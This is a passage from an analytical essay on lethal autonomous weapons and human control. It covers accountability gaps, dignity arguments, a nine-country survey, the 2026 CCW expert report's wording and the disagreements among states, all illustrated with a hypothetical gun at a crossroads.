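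The commander may share the blame for not setting a maximum range despite knowing how little the camera shows. Command responsibility in the strict sense would arise only if the operator had committed crimes, such as deliberately shooting villagers on earlier nights, and the commander had let them continue.

Now suppose the gun was under pre-authorised engagement and nobody was watching. Responsibility is easier to trace, contrary to what Sparrow's argument might suggest, because a commander who knew that villagers used the road ordered the gun to be used this way. An order to fire at every upright shape there may itself be unlawful, because it does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The commander is the obvious person to investigate, though a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew and intended.

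If the operator had a stop button but was looking at the drone's pictures, the army might be tempted to investigate the operator instead of the commander. The operator would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the commander's order.

A gap in responsibility appears only if everybody was careful. If the staff had good evidence that the village was empty, and the software had passed demanding tests but then misread a handcart in a way no test had revealed, Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is to blame, provided the standard was high enough. But a careful operator can also make an honest mistake, so a death can be nobody's fault even when a person fires the weapon. With remote control, though, a person decided to shoot and can tell the victim's family why. Sparrow thinks the family is owed that explanation, and software logs would be a poor substitute.

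The state has its own responsibility, whether or not anyone is convicted. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Soldiers deploy the gun and set its instructions, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

This closes part of the gap, since a state can pay and change its methods. But under this rule it owes compensation only if somebody broke the law. If everyone took all feasible precautions, any payment may be voluntary. Governments also usually bring such claims against each other, so the villager's family may have no court to go to. And a state cannot go to prison, so this does not meet Sparrow's demand for a person who can justly take the blame.

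### Death by a machine that cannot understand it

Some critics would object to how the villager died even if a court convicted the commander and the army paid the family. They would object just as much if the gun had correctly shot an enemy soldier. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) sets out two versions of this objection. Peter Asaro holds that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement, and that the law of armed conflict presupposes one because its rules, unlike those of chess, need interpretation. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object and leaves no possibility of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He thinks it also harms the dignity of the people on whose behalf it kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision.

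Both men would still object if the weapon obeyed the law as well as a human. They argue, roughly, that respect for a person's dignity requires whoever decides to kill them to understand what a life is worth, and that a machine cannot understand this, however accurate it becomes. Heyns has also applied the idea to law enforcement, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force there an "affront to human dignity".

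Dignity is a difficult basis for a rule against autonomous weapons. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it "an essentially open concept", which lets even fierce adversaries use the same language. That is useful for drafting treaties, but two governments can both endorse human dignity and still disagree about whether an autonomous weapon violates it. They can't settle that disagreement by appealing to the word alone.

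Another objection to the dignity argument is that it also applies to older weapons, since mines and shells kill people without understanding them or giving them a chance to plead. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to agree on a feature that all such weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* notes that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly without medical care, and asks whether a precise weapon that kills at once might be an improvement. Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but concludes that other weapons offend dignity too, and advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

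The comparison with mines is weaker than it looks, because many states have banned anti-personnel mines, and people can consistently object to both mines and autonomous weapons. Artillery is a stronger comparison, since hardly anybody wants to ban it. Simpson and Müller say that only a romantic longing for medieval chivalry could make artillery seem unacceptable now. They think that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and they expect people's horror of killer robots to fade as robots become familiar. They may be right that it will fade, but people can also get used to things that are wrong.

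Artillery also differs from the gun at the crossroads. The officer who orders a barrage usually cannot see the people it will kill, but does decide to attack that position at that time, on the latest information. The last human decision about the gun was made at dusk and concerned nobody in particular. If dignity requires a human decision about each attack, artillery can often meet that requirement and the gun does not. This version of the argument is more defensible than a general horror of machines, but it also counts against some human decisions, because an operator who taps "approve" without looking has not considered the person on the road either.

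### What people in nine countries think

Many people share these moral objections, though perhaps less firmly than campaigners hope. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

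Respondents also rated, again from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives the average answers.

| Country | AI suggests attack options | AI system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
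| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The automatic system got the lowest rating of the six uses in every country, but its rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Removing the human lowered the rating by at most 0.65 points compared with software that suggests attacks. People agreed strongly with the principle but gave lukewarm ratings to a system that seems to violate it.

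The wording may explain some of this. Respondents read about a *defence* system and "enemy units", with no mention of villagers, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, against 6.6 per cent in China. People with strong objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. The figures therefore probably overstate support somewhat. The survey also didn't include Ukraine or Russia, where people have the most experience of these weapons.

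Principled opposition had almost no connection with people's overall view of military AI. For the automatic system, an increase of one standard deviation in opposition was associated with a rating 0.17 points lower. The same increase in how beneficial people thought AI was for society was associated with a rating 0.74 points higher. Attitudes to autonomous weapons may therefore shift with people's experience of AI at work and at home, as Simpson and Müller's prediction would suggest, though a single survey cannot show a trend. The public says it wants human control, but the ratings give governments little reason to expect a backlash if they weaken their promise of it for a weapon they describe as defensive.

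## The text on human control that states agreed in 2026

In September 2026 governments weakened their shared wording on human control, but the report that contains it also records more agreement on autonomous weapons than the CCW's parties had reached before. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted the report by consensus, which makes it the closest thing to a common standard for judging national assurances.

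### A report that binds nobody

The report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026) is not a treaty and does not bind any state. The Group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which, as SIPRI explains, left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The day before adoption, France reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN made this and several other transcripts with speech-recognition software, so single words in them may be wrong.

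The report is not legally binding, but many of its clauses restate rules that already bind states, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The report also includes a request that the treaty's review conference endorse these elements and decide how the work should continue. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the conference agreed in November only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided.

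The Group had worked for most of its three years from a "rolling text", which its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. By Thursday 3 September several delegations were ready to accept his latest draft. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions.

The deletions came on Friday. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, describes a closed session with the UN's cameras off and no civil-society observers present. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The Chair had proposed that delegations "stop the clock", so the meeting's report is dated Friday, although Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours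 of Saturday.

Paragraph numbers changed as clauses were deleted, which makes commentary on the drafts confusing. The clause on legal reviews of new weapons was paragraph 39 on Wednesday, 38 on Thursday and 37 by Friday afternoon.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons that the report covers. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, contains an earlier version. It describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The American directive has only "select and engage". Adding "identify" could narrow the category a little, because a system that leaves identification to a person might fall outside it.

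A few hours before adoption, the Chair stated for the record how the Group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The Group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

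Suppose a manufacturer sells the gun at the crossroads as a remotely operated weapon, but its software includes an automatic mode that the army's orders forbid. On the Chair's understanding, the gun is an autonomous weapon even on a night when the operator does all the aiming and firing. If the definition depended on the gun's intended purpose, the army could argue that it was not. American policy does take intended purpose into account. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

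The capability test is harder to evade, but it is difficult to apply to a gun that needs only a software update to fire by itself. Such a gun probably isn't capable of this before the update, but it could become capable overnight, and no inspector could see the difference from outside.

Delegations also asked what paragraph 25 meant by a "specific group of targets". The Chair answered that it means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people instead give the system a category and the system works out which objects belong to that category, it is still a lethal autonomous weapon.

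At the crossroads, an operator might watch three soldiers take cover behind a wall, mark all three and order the gun to fire at them when they reappear. Those three soldiers are a specific group. If a commander instead orders the gun to fire at anyone who comes up the north road before six, the target is a category, because the commander doesn't know who will come. Without this distinction, the commander could call tonight's enemy soldiers a specific group and claim that the gun was not selecting anybody. However, the Chair read his explanation into the record only as an understanding, and paragraph 25(c) lets states revise the characterisation later.

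The word "lethal" restricts the category less than it seems to. In the December draft, a system still counted if it could be used merely to damage objects or injure people. The Chair confirmed that paragraph 25(b) concerns effects and does not exclude a capable system. A Phalanx gun would therefore count, as would a turret that shoots down drones by itself. Neither would be illegal for that reason, because paragraph 25 only defines which weapons the other paragraphs cover.

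### How "human" moved to the other side of "control"

The December draft, which no longer included the word "meaningful", required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons complied with international law. In the last week, the Chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. He used the same order when he presented the adopted report, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

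Delegations argued about the change on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Israel had objected that some readers would take the old phrase to mean that a human must control the system the whole time it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses, but that the judgement the law requires must remain human. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States had complained in 2025 that combining the terms "in a single package" made different interpretations more likely.

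On the other side, Portugal said that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the Group to put "human" before both nouns. Greece also preferred the old word order, but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercised the control. The draft let them exercise it "directly or indirectly", which Bangladesh worried could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

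The word order has practical consequences. "Human judgement and control" naturally means that people do both. In "control and human judgement", a timer or a limit on how far the gun can turn might count as the control, and the commander's order at dusk as the judgement. An army could then meet both requirements without anyone watching the road at ten past two. But the old phrase was not much stricter, because "context-appropriate" gave armies wide discretion and the December draft listed limits on time and area among the ways to exercise control. Human Rights Watch reads even the final report as affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

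A more important proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The Group could have met the second objection by limiting the requirement to weapons that fire at people. The Chair's summary of the adopted report includes no such requirement.

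The ICRC, which usually asks for more restrictions than armies want, didn't insist on direct control of the weapon either. It told the meeting that the law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this view, a person must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the shots do, but doesn't have to be able to steer every shot.

The phrase also lost some of its legal scope. In December the standard was international law, "in particular" international humanitarian law. The Chair describes the adopted requirement as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, wording that Britain thought would cover all the relevant obligations. Human Rights Watch considers the result narrower, covering humanitarian law alone. The difference would be clearest if an army used the same gun to enforce the village curfew, because human rights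 law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort.

### What people have to do to exercise control

A phrase this general depends on the measures attached to it. The December draft listed five, all of which states "should" take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics.
- Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
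- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it deactivates or destroys itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These limits would have helped at the crossroads more than any adjective in front of "control". A limit of one engagement per order, for instance, would have made the gun stop after the first figure and wait for a new human decision. That would have been close to the fresh judgement for each attack that Roff and Moyes want. But the draft that delegations debated on 1 September did not mention the number of engagements, and the ICRC and several states asked for the reference to be restored. The restriction to military objects had been removed by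 July.

The measures are in paragraph 36, in the numbering that delegations used on the last afternoon. The one on mission parameters appears to remain in 36(d), since Türkiye declared that 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised. If so, a gun that widened its own firing area because it inferred that the commander would approve would breach the text. This would limit how far a machine could be treated like a subordinate who may use initiative.

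Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC argued that all of them were necessary for any autonomous weapon, with only the details varying. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to their circumstances. Under Canada's approach, the villagers could face a gun that has a time limit but no reliable way to stop it, because its army thinks the time limit is enough. The ICRC's approach would require both.

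Of the text removed on the last day, one clause got most of the attention. In the December draft, it called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular about the effects of the identifying, selecting and engaging functions. A commander could arguably make such an assessment at dusk, before the weapon selects any target. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also relaying the Washington Post, describes the clause as a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That description could suggest that states had agreed on per-target approval and then abandoned it, but the draft's wording seems weaker. A requirement for a person to check every target before every shot would have ruled out the weapons that paragraph 25 describes, which the rest of the text assumes states may sometimes use lawfully.

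The loss of the clause still matters because an investigator could have used it to ask the commander to show what legal assessment a human had made of the gun's targeting. Without it, the commander can point to a general duty of control and human judgement, and the investigator has to argue about what that duty includes.

### Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit

The December draft prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC considered this clause (paragraph 32 in July) essential. Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

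The clause builds on the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which already covers weapons whose effects "cannot be limited as required" (quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, 2025). The draft added that users must be able to anticipate the effects, which is harder than limiting them when a weapon chooses its own targets.

Anticipating a weapon's effects can't mean knowing exactly who will be hit, and Singapore argued that the law is based on expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. But anticipating the effects isn't enough. Suppose the commander expects 20 people to use the road during the night and knows from earlier nights that about four will be villagers. If the gun fires at everyone, the commander can anticipate quite accurately that about a fifth of the people it shoots will be civilians. The order still fails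 because it does nothing to limit the effect to soldiers.

On Thursday the Chair removed a related paragraph. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The Chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this. A rule that covers only use still lets armies buy such weapons, and an army that already has a thousand of these guns will be reluctant to keep them in storage when its front line begins to give way.

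### Testing, predictability and accountability

Under the December draft, states would have had to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limits, through testing, "realistic simulations" and training. The draft did not include the words "predictable" and "reliable". By July the text also required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch points out that none of these four words appear in the report the Group adopted.

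States had disagreed during the week over the terms for predictability, reliability and traceability. In the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Ukraine defended the first two as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want both. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". Britain noted that none of the terms it discussed had a distinct legal meaning. It also corrected a likely misunderstanding about "traceable". In this field, the word usually means that people can reconstruct how an AI system produced an output, from its data to its decision logic. It does not mean tracing a death to a responsible person, although reconstructing the output may help with that.

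In place of these words, the report requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", as the Chair put it. This still partly covers predictability, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, and much the same is true of reliability. Losing explainability and traceability weakens the text more. Tests could show that the gun at the crossroads usually spares villagers without revealing that it does so because they tend to carry lanterns, and the army would discover this only when the gun fired on a villager whose lantern had gone out. After a killing, investigators without a record of the software's inputs and decisions would have trouble finding the cause.

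The last changes also removed the references to design and development. Under the December version, states had to take the text's requirements into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. The five-second warning and the layout of the operator's screen are design decisions, and operators can do little in the field to correct bad ones. The legal reviews in paragraph 37 partly make up for this removal if reviewers examine the controls as well as the ammunition. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons under Article 36.

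Under the December draft, states and individuals remained responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states had to investigate incidents that might involve violations. According to the Chair, the adopted report contains measures on responsibility and accountability. But on Thursday he had already shortened the paragraph on investigations to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". The army that put the gun at the crossroads would therefore have considerable freedom to decide how to investigate the villager's death and whether to look beyond the operator.

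### What the ICRC wanted to add

In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, but proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

The more far-reaching addition would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any others whose target profile represents a person. Existing treaties define anti-personnel mines in nearly the same words. The prohibition would depend on what triggers the weapon, so it would not protect people inside a tank that matches a stored profile of tanks.

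The ICRC gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It expects the weapons to spread to policing and other security work, where killing without a human decision would probably violate human rights law. It fears that armed groups, criminals and terrorists would acquire or modify them.

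The surrender argument is the most persuasive of these for a gun at a crossroads, because it holds even if every civilian has left. The argument about criminals is weaker because a group that already ignores the law will not obey a new ban, although a ban could leave fewer of these weapons for it to steal or copy. A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply to the surrender argument that software may one day recognise raised hands more reliably than a tired soldier does. The ICRC would then still have its other two reasons, but a complete ban on the battlefield would be harder to justify.

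The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A tank's status as a lawful target very rarely changes, but other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. Matching the shape of a bus, for example, would not show whether it was carrying soldiers or schoolchildren.

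The ICRC believes the December draft included a version of this limit when it referred to "military objects". Reinstating it would let armies keep most of their existing automatic defences. Small drones are harder to classify because soldiers often use models that anyone can buy. A turret that shoots at every quadcopter may target objects that are military only by use, and could bring down a journalist's or farmer's drone. Negotiators would need to decide whether a drone carrying a grenade has become military by nature.

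### The crossroads under the agreed text

The table shows how the text applies to the vehicle under each control arrangement. The upper three rows are for a gun that has no mode in which it can fire by itself. A gun with such a mode falls under the text in every row because of the capability test.

| Arrangement | Is the gun a lethal autonomous weapon? | Is its use on people at the crossroads compatible with the text? | Would the ICRC's additions change this? |
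|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | No | The text does not cover it; existing law does | No |
| Software-aided aiming | No | The same | No |
| Per-target approval | No, because it cannot engage without a person | The same | No |
| Supervised operation | Yes | Doubtful, and it depends on whether the operator has a real chance to stop the gun | Yes, they would forbid it |
| Pre-authorised engagement | Yes | Not with villagers on the road; possibly on an empty one | Yes, they would forbid it |

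The order at dusk probably fails because it did not limit the effects to soldiers, although it limited the area and the hours and the commander exercised human judgement in giving it. The order would violate humanitarian law even without the Geneva report, but the report adds a more specific list of questions for an investigator to ask the commander.

Under supervised operation, a stop button supports the army's case only if it limits the gun's effects in practice. It does not limit them while the operator is watching the drone's pictures.

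When each target needs human approval, an operator who taps "approve" within a second for every box on the screen exercises hardly any judgement. Oddly, the agreed text on human judgement does not apply to this operator, because the gun cannot engage without the tap. It also does not apply to a headquarters that approves hundreds of recommended strikes a day. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias only for lethal autonomous weapons, but the experiments on people who defer to software mostly concern systems that leave the last step to a human. Existing law still requires the people who give these approvals to verify their targets.

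If the village is empty and the commander's own soldiers have another way back, the same dusk order might well comply. The army could have tested the gun, limited its area and hours, trained the staff and put a responsible officer in charge, and still nobody would have to look at the person on the road before the gun fired. If that person is an enemy soldier coming to surrender, existing law forbids the attack once the surrender is clear. An army whose gun cannot recognise raised hands would therefore have trouble showing that it had limited the gun's effects. It could reply that surrenders at night are rare. Under the ICRC's ban that reply would be irrelevant, because the gun would not be allowed to select people as targets.

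## Where governments disagree

Every government that joined the September consensus accepted the words "control and human judgement", but they do not agree on what the words mean. When the same governments met in Geneva the following week to prepare for the review conference, Austria said that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia called human control an important part of complying with humanitarian law. Despite these similar statements, Austria wants a treaty and Russia does not.

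Governments disagree about whether people must control each attack, who decides how much control is enough, and whether existing law needs additions. A government's assurance that humans always control the weapons means little until that government has answered all three questions.

### Control over each attack

A few hours before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September.

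This excludes less than it seems to, because a rule that a person must judge each attack doesn't require constant control either. At the crossroads, the operator could approve a shot at one figure, let the software aim and fire, and look away until the next figure appeared. Türkiye's statement leaves open whether the country would accept even that rule. Türkiye said that a weapon may act by itself within limits that a human authorised earlier, which sounds like the order at dusk. But its examples were navigation and self-protection, which are easier to defend than shooting at anyone who comes up the road.

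Israel had raised a similar worry about continuous control during the drafting. The United States objects to any fixed threshold. According to the Lieber Institute, its delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith is a weak test, because the commander at dusk may honestly have believed that only soldiers would come. "Care" is more demanding, because a careful commander would have asked who used the well. But neither word settles whether anyone must make a new judgement when a figure appears.

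The United States praised the experts' report for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary. The agreed phrase no longer has "human" before "control", which may have made it easier for the US government to accept. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate" involvement, also leaves open whether a human must control the weapons.

Austria's "always" is the strongest word any of these governments used, but it doesn't settle what control requires. Someone with a working stop button could be said to remain in control all night without deciding to shoot anybody. Austria wants negotiators to draw "the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable" in a new protocol, but did not say in its statement where the line should be. Norway, which also wants negotiations, told the meeting that states have yet to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy. The governments that want new rules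 therefore agree more about negotiating them than about what the rules would require.

The positions of China and Ukraine are less clear. China welcomed the report and supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention, but it didn't mention control. Ukraine did not speak in this debate. A week earlier it had defended predictability and reliability as common sense, but those are qualities of the weapon and don't specify what the person has to do.

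### Who decides how much is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide on the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves. In the crossroads example, the army that gave the order at dusk would also decide whether that order was enough control. The villagers' government might disagree, but it would have no shared standard to appeal to.

There is some case for letting each state define human control for itself. Armies have different weapons, radios and training, and the people who operate a gun probably know its weaknesses better than diplomats do. A detailed public rule could also help an enemy work out when the gun is not allowed to fire. But a government that sets its own definition of control will find it almost impossible to break its promise of control.

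Türkiye would also leave much to national decisions. It reads "must" in the report as referring only to a state's existing duties, and it expects each state to review new weapons under its own obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which is a normal position for an arms-producing country. Outsiders could still learn a lot from test results, such as how often a gun fires at people with their hands up, without seeing any code.

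The American standard of "appropriate" judgement also lets the army that uses the weapon decide what is appropriate. But the United States did suggest smaller groups to work on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states describe how they carry out their duties. India made a similar proposal. Such exchanges could be more informative than any assurance if armies disclosed figures on how carefully their operators check targets, but an army with embarrassing figures can withhold them.

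Austria considers national discretion part of the problem, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A common standard would also help soldiers, because allies often fight together. If one army's software proposes a target and another army's gun fires at it, both armies must agree on who is supposed to check the target.

### Whether existing law is enough

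Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It also expects these weapons to reduce harm. The Lieber Institute sets out three arguments that American delegates make repeatedly:

- Existing law already demands human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions.
- A fixed standard of control would put an army at a disadvantage against opponents who observe no such limit.
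- People remain accountable throughout, from the lawyers who review a weapon to the operators who use it.

Much of what people fear from autonomous guns is already illegal, and the order at dusk very probably is too, so the first argument works well for the crossroads as it stands. A new treaty wouldn't supply the evidence that a prosecutor needs.

The argument for having a person check each target is weaker when a village is empty and only enemy soldiers use the road. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law requires a person to look at each soldier before the gun fires in that case, so a government that says existing law is sufficient has not told its citizens whether anyone will do so.

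"Existing law" differs somewhat from state to state. Türkiye pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed duties on precautions and the duty to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol either. Türkiye also declined to accept that the report's "must" clauses reflect customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined a treaty. Most governments accept the basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom, so the differences are mainly in details, such as when an army must repeat its legal review of a weapon. Those details are important for a gun whose software changes every few months.

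The United States itself listed that question among those that need more time, along with how the existing rules apply to the use of these weapons. This is a significant concession, because rules can't give a commander much guidance while governments are still working out how they apply. The United States would reply that explaining a law is different from adding to it, and that military manuals and courts have always filled in the details of general rules. That is fair, and it supports the case for written guidance, but it doesn't show that the law is clear now.

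Brazil believes existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, and it told the meeting that the final report failed to recognise this prohibition. The ICRC also said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. A government that thinks the law already forbids such weapons should lose little by repeating the ban. Some delegations may have thought the word "anticipate" went beyond the existing rule, in which case they disagreed with Brazil about what the law already prohibits.

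The argument about unrestrained opponents can support either side, because a treaty would remove the disadvantage if it bound those opponents and worsen it if they refused to join. Singapore told the meeting that many would see a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective without the states best able to build and use these weapons. Because Russia and the United States both oppose such an instrument, Singapore's point is probably the best argument against hurrying.

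A binding protocol that repeated "control and human judgement" would still leave the human role undefined, because states already interpret that phrase differently. The case for a treaty is much stronger for specific limits that current law lacks, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Guidelines can go into more detail, but a government can drop them whenever they become inconvenient. Norway and Switzerland would accept a combination of binding and non-binding rules. This seems sensible, because a treaty could set the few most important limits and leave details such as screen layouts and warning times to guidance that experts can update.

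The table sorts the eight governments by the three questions. Some answers are inferences, because diplomats rarely address the questions in this form.

| State | Must a human control each attack? | Who decides what is sufficient? | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humans must "always" remain in control, but it has not defined this | States together, in a common rule | Yes, a binding protocol |
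| Russia | No common requirement | Each state | No |
| Türkiye | Not constantly or directly; otherwise unclear | Each state, within its own obligations | No |
| United States | It depends on the weapon and the mission | Its own commanders and officials | No, but states should explain the existing law further |
| United Kingdom | It depends on the context | Its defence ministry | Reportedly resisted binding rules in November |
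| China | Unclear | Unclear, but it wants consensus on the next steps | Supports developing rules, without specifying whether they should bind |
| Israel | Objected to wording that might imply continuous control | Unclear | Opposed binding rules in November |
| Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

No government in the table has clearly committed itself to a human decision about each attack, and that includes Austria.

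### How many states want binding rules

Campaigners and diplomats give very different numbers of supporters because they count support for different things. The smallest figures are for joint statements. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the convention's African parties. Ireland said these two statements amounted to a call for negotiations from a majority of the parties. By then, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations.

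In 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among the eight that abstained. The resolution stressed an urgent need to address concerns about these weapons and asked for a report on states' views, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

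Later resolutions went somewhat further, while support for discussing the problem stayed high and fairly flat. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its work on an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In committee, 156 states voted for it, 5 voted against, and 8 abstained. The full assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The campaign's most recent count of supporting states is 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

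The most relevant figure is the one for binding rules. About 100 countries backed them in November, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). If all of these are parties to the convention, they make up

100 ÷ 128 ≈ 78 per cent

of its members, which would be enough to win under almost any voting rule except the one the convention uses.

### The review conference

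Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. In a video message to delegates, he asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

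The seven countries needed consensus. This rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, but besides protecting a state from rules it dislikes, it lets that state stop a hundred others from using the convention to bind themselves.

Russia had already raised a procedural dispute at the September meeting, where it objected to observers who make "accusatory, politicized statements" against states, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening day. It agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental and regional organisations kept to their own specialities and accused nobody. It added that this agreement set no precedent for November, so the dispute was still open when the conference began.

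Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, describes how Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued the work through informal talks, but they still needed Russia's agreement at the end.

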